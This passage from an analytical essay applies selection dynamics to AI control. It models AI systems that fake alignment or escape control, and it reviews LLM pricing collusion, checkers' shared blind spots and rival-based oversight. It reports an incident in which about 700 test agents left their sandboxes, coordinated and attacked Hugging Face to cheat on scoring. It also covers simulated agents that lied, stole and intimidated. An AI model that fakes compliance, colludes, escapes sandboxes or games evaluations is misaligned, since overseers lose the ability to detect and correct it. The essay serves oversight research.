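Lo and Zhao make this comparison precise. Their main model asks when it pays an AI lineage to serve people, but they also model direct control, in which people restrict the copying of instances they judge to be self-directed. They assume four heritable types:

- Self-directed instances put everything into copying themselves and risk a penalty.
- Compliant instances serve people, which costs them 10% of their copies.
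- Display instances are also self-directed, but give up 15% of their copies to look aligned.
- Escape instances give up 20% to copy themselves through channels that people do not control.

The penalty π is the fraction of its copies that an instance loses when people classify it as self-directed. In Lo and Zhao's example, people misjudge one self-directed instance in ten and one compliant instance in ten. Display and escape instances always avoid the penalty. Relative to an unpenalised self-directed instance, the four types leave these numbers of copies:

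Self-directed: 1 − 0.9π

Compliant: 0.9 × (1 − 0.1π)

Display: 0.85

Escape: 0.80

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Type that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Display |

Compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. A lighter penalty does not outweigh the disadvantage of serving people. With a heavier one, compliant instances that people misjudge lose so much that faking becomes the better strategy.

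If *c* is the cost of compliance, *d* the cost of display or escape, whichever is lower, and *ε* the error rate, the band runs from

*c* / (1 − 2*ε* + *cε*) to (*d* − *c*) / [*ε*(1 − *c*)]

A more accurate test widens the range of penalties that favour compliance from both ends. If the error rate in the example falls from 10% to 5%, the upper limit rises above 1, so even a complete ban on copying self-directed instances would not be too harsh. Making fakery more costly also helps. If display and escape both cost more than 19%, the upper limit again disappears, but if display costs less than about 11.1%, no penalty favours compliance. "Stricter" can therefore mean a more accurate test, which always helps compliance in this model, or a harsher penalty, which may not.

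The upper limit depends on the strong assumption that people never penalise fakers but wrongly penalise one compliant instance in ten. If they penalised both equally often, fakers would do worse than compliant instances at every penalty, because display takes more effort than compliance. The assumption is most plausible for a test that systems can learn to pass perfectly, since a system shaped to look compliant may look more compliant than one that actually is.

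Display would also spread slowly. At a penalty of 90%, it leaves only about 4% more copies per generation than compliance. If it began a hundredth as common as compliance, it would need about 124 AI generations to catch up, or 31 to 124 years at the generation lengths Lo and Zhao use. The same penalty would nearly wipe out openly self-directed systems within a few generations. Early results would therefore look excellent, and most of the improvement would be real for a long time.

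### After control ends

Lo and Zhao ask what happens if control produces a population of compliant AI systems, but people then stop restricting which systems copy themselves, or lose the ability to do so. Selection then depends on whatever rewards and repairs people still offer. If these favour an aligned share of 40%, the population moves towards 40% from any starting mix that includes a type with that share. If they favour no alignment, the least aligned remaining type takes over.

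For example, suppose that people restore failed systems at random and give no rewards, that full alignment lowers a system's fitness by 5%, and that shocks are rare. Over 50 AI generations, about one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, of its starting value. If aligned systems made up 99% of the population when control ended, their share would fall to about 88% after one human generation, 37% after two and 4% after three.

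After controls end, alignment fades more slowly if people still treat aligned systems somewhat better. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases, in which the aligned share of the population moved towards 48%, 38% and 20%. The aligned share still averaged at least 87% during the first human generation after control ended, and the median time to get close to these levels ranged from 12 to 45 human generations. People needed an aligned share of at least 33%, so the population heading for 20% would have become dangerous long after everyone who ended the controls had died.

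This result assumes that alignment is still a competitive disadvantage after control ends and that people treat AI the same way as before. It also requires that some less-aligned variants survive control or appear later. If control had eliminated every variant with an aligned share below 80%, the average could not fall below 80% until training or rewriting produced a worse one. Developers could also notice the decline and restore control, if they still had the means. The result is therefore an objection to using control only temporarily, but not to maintaining it.

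People's control over AI systems may weaken before anyone decides to give it up. In another part of the model, people can penalise AI systems only to the extent that they keep skills that do not depend on AI. Keeping those skills reduces people's reproduction by 30% but protects them when AI fails. With 50 AI generations per human generation and a failure in 1% of them, selection favours independence for everyone. People can then impose the model's maximum penalty of 50%, which is enough to favour compliance when complying puts an AI system at a 20% disadvantage. If failures occur in only 0.2% of AI generations, the favoured level of independence falls to about 32% and the penalty to 16%, which is too low to offset that disadvantage.

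More reliable AI could therefore make people less able to control it. Lo and Zhao again model the change as spreading through human births, but a company that lays off its human auditors because the software rarely fails loses their skills immediately.

### What a clean record rules out

As Müller and colleagues warned, behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. A system that fails in a fraction *q* of cases has a (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* independent trials. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A perfect record over 3,000 trials therefore rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

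After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so ruling out rates above 1 in a million would take roughly 3 million clean trials. A system that handled a million requests a day and failed on 1 in 1,000 would fail about 1,000 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are spelling mistakes, but not if they are unauthorised payments.

Long tests still select for reliability. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 variants that fail once in 100 cases, 1,000 that fail once in 1,000 and 1,000 that fail once in 10,000. The developer runs each variant through 3,000 trials and keeps only the variants that never fail. Almost certainly none of the first group would survive, but about 50 of the second and 740 of the third would. If the differences are heritable, the next generation will fail much less often.

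Running more trials helps only with failures that the trials can trigger. Ofria's first evaders would have passed 3 million trials with the same inputs, because they never copied themselves when those inputs appeared. An AI agent that misbehaves only when it controls real money could pass any number of tests with pretend money. More trials would eliminate its less reliable competitors but not this agent, so its share of the population would grow.

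### Changing what pays

Besides using longer tests and harsher penalties, people who breed AI systems can vary the tests, inspect a model's internal workings, withdraw whole lineages and reward honesty. Each of these can change which systems leave the most copies, but not always in the way people intend.

Varying the tests makes it less useful to recognise any particular one. Hawkins and colleagues note that modern pesticides act on specific targets to spare other species, which makes resistance easier to evolve. One altered site in a single protein accounts for most cases of resistance to one group of fungicides. A safety test that always checks the same narrow behaviour is vulnerable for the same reason. But varying the tests does not remove the pressure to evade them. *Recognition–decision–execution*, a paper on antimicrobial systems that act only when triggered, argues that irregular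 exposure changes the form of the selection pressure on bacteria but not its strength. Similarly, in Ofria's second attempt, random inputs defeated the organisms that recognised the test but favoured those that misbehaved only occasionally.

Inspecting a model's internals could reveal dangerous tendencies that have not yet shown in its behaviour. It would also make compliance harder to fake, which in Lo and Zhao's terms widens the range of useful penalties. But if developers use inspection to choose which models to copy, it becomes another test, and selection will favour models whose internals merely look safe. Developers can limit this by keeping one inspection method out of the choice between versions and using it to check whether their overall approach is working. If that method finds deception, they should change how they build the models instead of releasing whichever version passes.

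Withdrawing whole lineages reduces the benefit of evading a test, because the evader's descendants can still be withdrawn later. In the opening example, each resistant copy had a 50% chance of surviving a round. If catching one copy led people to withdraw all its relatives, a lineage of ten resistant copies would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving the round. With an inaccurate test, the same rule would also remove many harmless systems. If people wrongly flagged one harmless copy in 1,000, they would withdraw a harmless lineage of 1,000 copies about 63% of the time. They would therefore need to confirm a fault before withdrawing a lineage.

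How well withdrawal works also depends on where the fault came from. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that quarantine can contain a new resistance mutation found in one area but does little if resistant variants already exist throughout a pest's range. Withdrawing one AI lineage would likewise achieve little if its rivals had inherited the same fault from a shared base model. Traits can also pass between lineages. House mice acquired resistance to rodenticide by interbreeding with another species, and developers can spread a fault by merging models or borrowing an agent's code.

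Rewards change the selection pressure most directly, provided that systems faking compliance cannot collect them. In Lo and Zhao's example, a bonus for passing the evaluation would go to every instance that fakes compliance but to only nine in ten of the compliant ones. Rewarding something people can verify, such as a system's report of a fault in its own work, is safer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that audits find 20% of hidden faults and that a developer withdraws every system in which it finds one. If the developer also withdraws systems that report their own faults, none of those survive, while 80% of the systems that conceal faults survive each round, so the policy selects for concealment. If the developer instead repairs reported faults and keeps those systems in use, they all survive, and the ratio of reporting to concealing systems grows by a factor of 1.25 per round. Starting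 from 1% of the population, reporting systems would become the majority after 21 rounds. The repairs would have to leave the tendency to report intact so that the next generation could inherit it.

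## Can rival AI systems keep one another in check?

As AI systems take on work that people cannot follow well enough to spot faults, the best available auditor may be another AI system, ideally one with a reason to look hard. Some writers therefore hope that rivalry among AI systems will protect people. Critics reply that rivals may cooperate or share the same blind spots, and that people could lose their influence even if rivals did neither.

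### Setting AI systems to watch one another

David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, sets out the hopeful view in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argues that the only method that has ever restrained powerful people is making them compete under rules, in arenas such as markets, courts and science. A lawyer, for example, looks for holes in an opponent's case in order to win. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability and wants AI systems to hold one another to account in the same way. A system that exposed another's harmful behaviour might earn more memory or processing power.

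Rival AI systems could keep one another in check even after they outgrow human understanding. Regulators have to anticipate an offence, agree on a rule and enforce it, and human institutions do this slowly. A rival as capable as the offender can react at once, even to something nobody thought to prohibit. The idea is older than language models, and an article on the Foresight Institute's website credits it to roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*.

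Brin does not think AI software produces true rivals by default. If one company runs every system, or a program spreads as countless copies, or many programs merge into one, there is no separate individual to hold responsible. He wants powerful systems to have roughly equal strength, registered names and what he calls a "Soul Kernel", a verified record kept in one particular computer. A system could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and other AI systems could query its kernel to check its identity. They could refuse to deal with any system that lacked one. A system that lost its kernel, for example after a court case, would have to persuade another trusted host to accept it. Brin (2023) adds on his blog that AI systems controlled by a single corporation or "politburo" cannot be rivals to one another.

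The engineer Eric Drexler reaches a similar conclusion without giving AI systems identities. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. Developers already build separate services, such as translation, each with a defined task and limited resources. Enough of these services, including some that develop new ones, could together do whatever a superintelligent agent could. A city planning a bridge might use one service to produce designs and another to find their weaknesses, and neither would need to plan anything else for the city.

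Drexler also considers whether such services might collude. Several systems can deceive someone together only if their lies are compatible. People can make this difficult by training the systems differently, giving them different information, denying them a shared memory and rewarding some of them for finding fault with the others.

Having several AI systems also makes it harder for one to seize power. If one of ten equally capable systems tries, it has a tenth of all AI capability and faces the other nine and the people they work for, whereas a system with no equals would face only people. The other nine could resist even if they don't care about people, as long as each has something to lose.

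This reasoning is strongest for slow, visible grabs for power, because opponents have time to notice and combine. It is weaker where attack is easier than defence. Even if nine systems would act to stop a tenth from releasing a dangerous virus, they might detect the attempt too late. Having many rival systems can also add risk during development, because races between developers become more dangerous as competitors are added.

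### Restraint without human control

Rivals can stop one another from taking everything and still divide up what belongs to someone weaker. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared the others' expansion. They preserved the balance between them partly by dividing up Poland, which no longer existed as a state by 1795. AI systems that checked one another just as effectively might still divide up what belongs to people.

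People could also lose out without any bargain among AI systems. In the main story of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, companies adopt software that does the work of managers. The most automated companies act fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another because slower partners hold them up. Critch calls the resulting network the production web. It grows very productive, but less and less of what it makes is for people. By the time people are sure that it is using up things they need to live, such as drinking water, its facilities are too widespread and too well defended to shut down.

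Every company in Critch's story has competitors, and no AI system takes over. Critch attributes the outcome to a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps. If a court closed one of the companies, another would serve its customers. Brin's proposal relies on rivals to expose misconduct, but they might not see any one company's actions here as misconduct. People would also still have to recognise bad behaviour and reward whoever reported it, even if, as Brin says, they would not have to define it in advance. In Critch's story, people understand what is happening too late.

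The story assumes that the owners of these companies either cannot see where the network is heading or cannot agree to stop it. AI advisers that served their owners well could help with the first problem by warning them. The second resembles overfishing, where each captain has a reason to keep fishing even if they know the stock is collapsing. Governments have ended some problems of this kind with quotas and treaties, so Critch's outcome is not inevitable, but rivalry among the competitors has never ended one.

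*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to states and culture. It argues that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Losses of influence can also reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on weakening the laws that protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way even if no AI system ever sought power.

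The argument about incentives does not establish how quickly people would lose influence. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they keep their pensions, partly because they vote. Legal rights can therefore outlast economic usefulness. But pensioners also have children who work, and most workers expect to retire, which gives workers reasons to support pensions. People who depended on an economy run by AI would have no such allies in it, unless the AI systems or their owners still cared about them.

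AI systems could therefore restrain one another without people remaining in charge. Rivalry supports human control only if a system loses something when people object to it. Brin's kernel partly meets this condition because the owner of the host computer can disown the system, but it would no longer do so if companies run by AI came to own the hosts.

### Do rivals stay rivals?

Rival sellers can stop competing because they earn more if they all keep prices high. Economists call this collusion. It can be explicit, when sellers agree on prices, or tacit, when each learns from the others' prices that undercutting them is unprofitable. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Assad and colleagues found signs of tacit collusion among German petrol stations. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%,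 although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. These algorithms were not language models.

Language models may collude more readily than earlier pricing programs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts that those programs learned by trial and error to charge above the competitive price, but they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Fish and colleagues then asked whether language models, which avoid these obstacles, would do the same without instructions to collude. Several experiments have since found language models charging above the competitive price.

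Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, examined what happens when software improves the agents' instructions. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each set the price of one product for 30 periods. Each could see the other's prices but not its costs, sales or profits. After the agents traded in four simulated markets, a language model read the records and rewrote the strategic advice given to both. The model did this three times. Tian told it to give only general advice, with no specific prices, and barred it from making the advice a channel for secret messages.

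The agents were already charging more than the competitive price before the first rewrite, and their total profit did not change significantly afterwards. But their prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn if a single owner set both prices. The final advice was to aim for a position relative to the competitor's price, avoid ties and stop experimenting after a couple of poor results. In an earlier version, the advice was to "ratchet" prices upward when a competitor's prices rose. The same pattern appeared in four markets that the rewriting model had never seen.

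Tian's agents were not full rivals. They used the same model and shared one set of instructions, which was rewritten to raise their combined profit. Two real companies would each want advice that raised their own profit. The evidence for improvement is also modest. If there were no real difference between the first and last rounds, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A simple correction for comparing three later rounds with the first would raise this to about 9%. The study shows that advice can help agents collude without mentioning collusion, so a regulator reading the advice might find nothing in it to prohibit.

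High prices do not prove collusion, since the sellers may be bad at competing. A cartel lasts because its members expect to lose by undercutting the others. To test for this, a researcher could force one agent to cut its price and see whether the other agent punished it. Tian did not report such a test.

Collusion may also be easy to break. In experiments reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that valued future profits raised prices by 22% when they ran on the model DeepSeek-R1. Telling agents not to collude was enough to bring prices down to 28% to 30% below the benchmark. But a company that profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction, so somebody would have to check that it did. Pairing a large model with a smaller one did not prevent collusion by itself and could even help it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller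 one followed.

### Seven hundred agents with one aim

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a much larger scale while OpenAI was testing them on hacking exercises. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were scored so that they could cheat.

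Each agent had its own exercise, and helping another agent usually brought it no benefit. Yet many shared what they found, and some risked failing their own exercise to run an experiment for the group. Others pressed hesitant agents to keep their promises. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them took part. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One decided it was malicious and stayed out, and another limited what it would do, but such doubts very rarely changed an agent's behaviour.

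These agents were closer to copies than to rivals. About 95% ran on a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Many also shared the problem that their exercises were impossible to solve as intended. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents coordinated but did not reproduce, so the incident was not an example of evolution. It is weak evidence about systems from competing companies, but it shows that giving AI systems separate tasks is not enough to make them check one another.

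Large conspiracies are normally hard to keep secret, but similarity among the agents can make it easier. Suppose each of 700 agents had a 1% chance of alerting a person. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. If they were so alike that either all or none would report, the chance would be 1%. Real copies fall somewhere in between, as the agent that stayed out shows.

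The agents also built a rough version of the reliable identities that Brin recommends. They used names, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically to make instructions within the group more trustworthy. At least 19 agents published keys that others could use to check their signatures. Reliable identities help courts hold AI systems responsible, but they also help systems that are breaking the rules trust one another.

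In one simulation, mixing models from different companies did not restrain agents based on Claude, and it may have made them behave worse. Emergence, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, put ten agents into each of five simulated towns for 15 days and forbade theft, violence and deception, according to the technology news site Verdict. The company recorded no violence in the town where all the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a town with several different models, agents based on Claude committed theft and intimidation.

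*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a second simulation in which agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. This is a warning for any scheme that relies on AI systems to accuse one another, because an accusation helps people only if somebody checks it. Both simulations are studies by Emergence, which promotes a different way of making agents safe and so benefits if ordinary safeguards look weak. Neither news report mentions repeated runs of the mixed town. Its results are a reason for independent researchers to repeat the experiment, but they are weak evidence of how often mixed groups go wrong.

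### Do rivals fail separately?

Even honest rivals provide little protection if they all overlook the same faults. Suppose five AI systems check a piece of work and each misses 20% of the faults. If their misses are independent, about 0.03% of faults (0.2⁵) get past all five.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. They all miss the 10% of faults that fall into it. Each checker's other misses are another 10% of all faults, which is one in nine of the remaining 90%. If those misses are independent, the share that gets past everyone is

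0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)⁵ ≈ 10.002%

This is more than 300 times the earlier figure, although each checker is as good as before. Adding 50 more checkers of the same kind would still leave 10% of faults undetected. Replacing one of the five with a checker that also misses 20% of faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the shared blind spot, would cut the figure to about 2%. Even an unrelated checker that missed half of all faults would cut it to about 5%, so adding a weaker checker without the blind spot can help more than adding any number of better ones that share it.

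These figures apply to accidental faults. A system that had identified the checkers' blind spot and was trying to get something past them would use that blind spot every time.

Language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one public set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers and the wrong ones were equally tempting, independent mistakes would match a third of the time. Some of the extra agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

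Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models improve. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A market in which AI systems assess one another could therefore reward systems for being alike, much as selection in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market usually left a single founding lineage. Both studies of shared errors rely mostly on questions with known answers, so the overlap might be smaller or larger when models are looking for sabotage or fraud.

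The Hugging Face investigation contains a more direct example. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and the same model had run about 5% of the agents under investigation. The Sol agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the Sol agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent then suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

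The investigators saw no specific sign that their agents were lying, and thought that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They did not compare Sol with another company's model, so its leniency may be common to language models in general and unrelated to kinship. The leniency undermines checking equally in either case, but if it is general, choosing a checker from another company would not help, and people would need a different kind of check, such as a person reading a sample of transcripts.

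### Designing rivalry that lasts

Brin, in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, asks for a diversity of designs and minds under fair competition, but leaves open how to achieve this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why this is difficult by distinguishing three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, systems with compatible goals get in one another's way. In conflict, systems with different goals harm one another or bystanders. In collusion, systems cooperate when people want them to compete. Remedies for one problem can worsen another. For example, a shared channel that lets delivery robots avoid collisions can also let pricing agents agree on a price.

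One answer is to control where AI systems can interact. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider the possibility that human-level general ability will first appear in a network of narrower agents that trade skills, rather than in a single agent. They propose that agents should trade inside "sandbox economies", markets with limited connections to the outside world. Rules would govern each transaction, people could audit the records, and each agent's reputation would follow it from one deal to the next. This would give people something to supervise in Critch's production web, where nobody is responsible for the whole. But the agents in the July incident were also supposed to be in separate sandboxes, and they communicated through a tool that OpenAI had given them for installing software. A sandbox economy would have many more openings because its agents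 need to trade with one another.

Monitoring the channels has limits too. Explicit collusion is the easiest kind to detect, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, but systems can also signal through their choice of words, the size of a bid or its timing. If developers train agents not to send messages that a monitor flags, they encourage these less visible methods, just as a narrow safety test selects for evasion.

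Another way to discourage collusion is to reward a system for reporting its partners. Many competition authorities already offer immunity or lower fines to the first member of a cartel that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The same could work for AI systems whose owners or training give them a reason to value the reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that collusion earns a system 10 a month and has a 5% chance of collapsing each month. Staying in is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 on average, so the reward for reporting must be above 200. If audits raise the monthly chance of collapse to 20%, staying in is worth only 50, and a smaller reward is enough. A regulator with a small budget for rewards can therefore compensate by auditing more often.

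The form of the reward also matters. Brin suggests giving memory and processing power to systems that expose others. This would help them run more copies of themselves, so selection would favour them, but it could also destroy the equality between systems on which his scheme depends. If each confirmed report brought 10% more computing power, a system with 25 more successes than its rivals would have nearly 11 times as much as they did. Paying the owner a fixed sum would avoid this, but would give the system less incentive to look for misconduct. People or a trusted court would have to confirm an accusation before giving any reward, or the scheme would favour systems that are good at accusing others, whether or not the accusations are true.

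Competition between AI companies may not last unless regulators protect it. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) argues that personal agents are harder to leave than chatbots, because they learn their users' preferences and connect to their bank accounts, calendars and email. Google bundles its agent with Search and Android, and Microsoft bundles its own with Office. Von Thun thinks the market could soon tip towards monopoly or oligopoly, and he recommends enforcing competition rules and requiring interoperability, so that rival agents can work with the same services. The article is an opinion piece, and von Thun directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Such agents are also very different from Drexler's bounded services, since one agent can buy products, send emails and make reservations for the same user.

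Competition rules would preserve a choice of companies, which is valuable in itself, but they would not guarantee that the companies' AI systems miss different faults. A regulator would count ten companies as ten competitors even if their agents all ran on the same model, but together those agents might be little better than one checker. A regulator could measure how often checkers miss the same faults by planting known faults and recording which checkers missed each one. In the five-checker example, all five would miss about 100 of 1,000 planted faults, whereas if the checkers were independent, there would probably be no fault that all five missed. The result would hold only for the kinds of fault the regulator planted.
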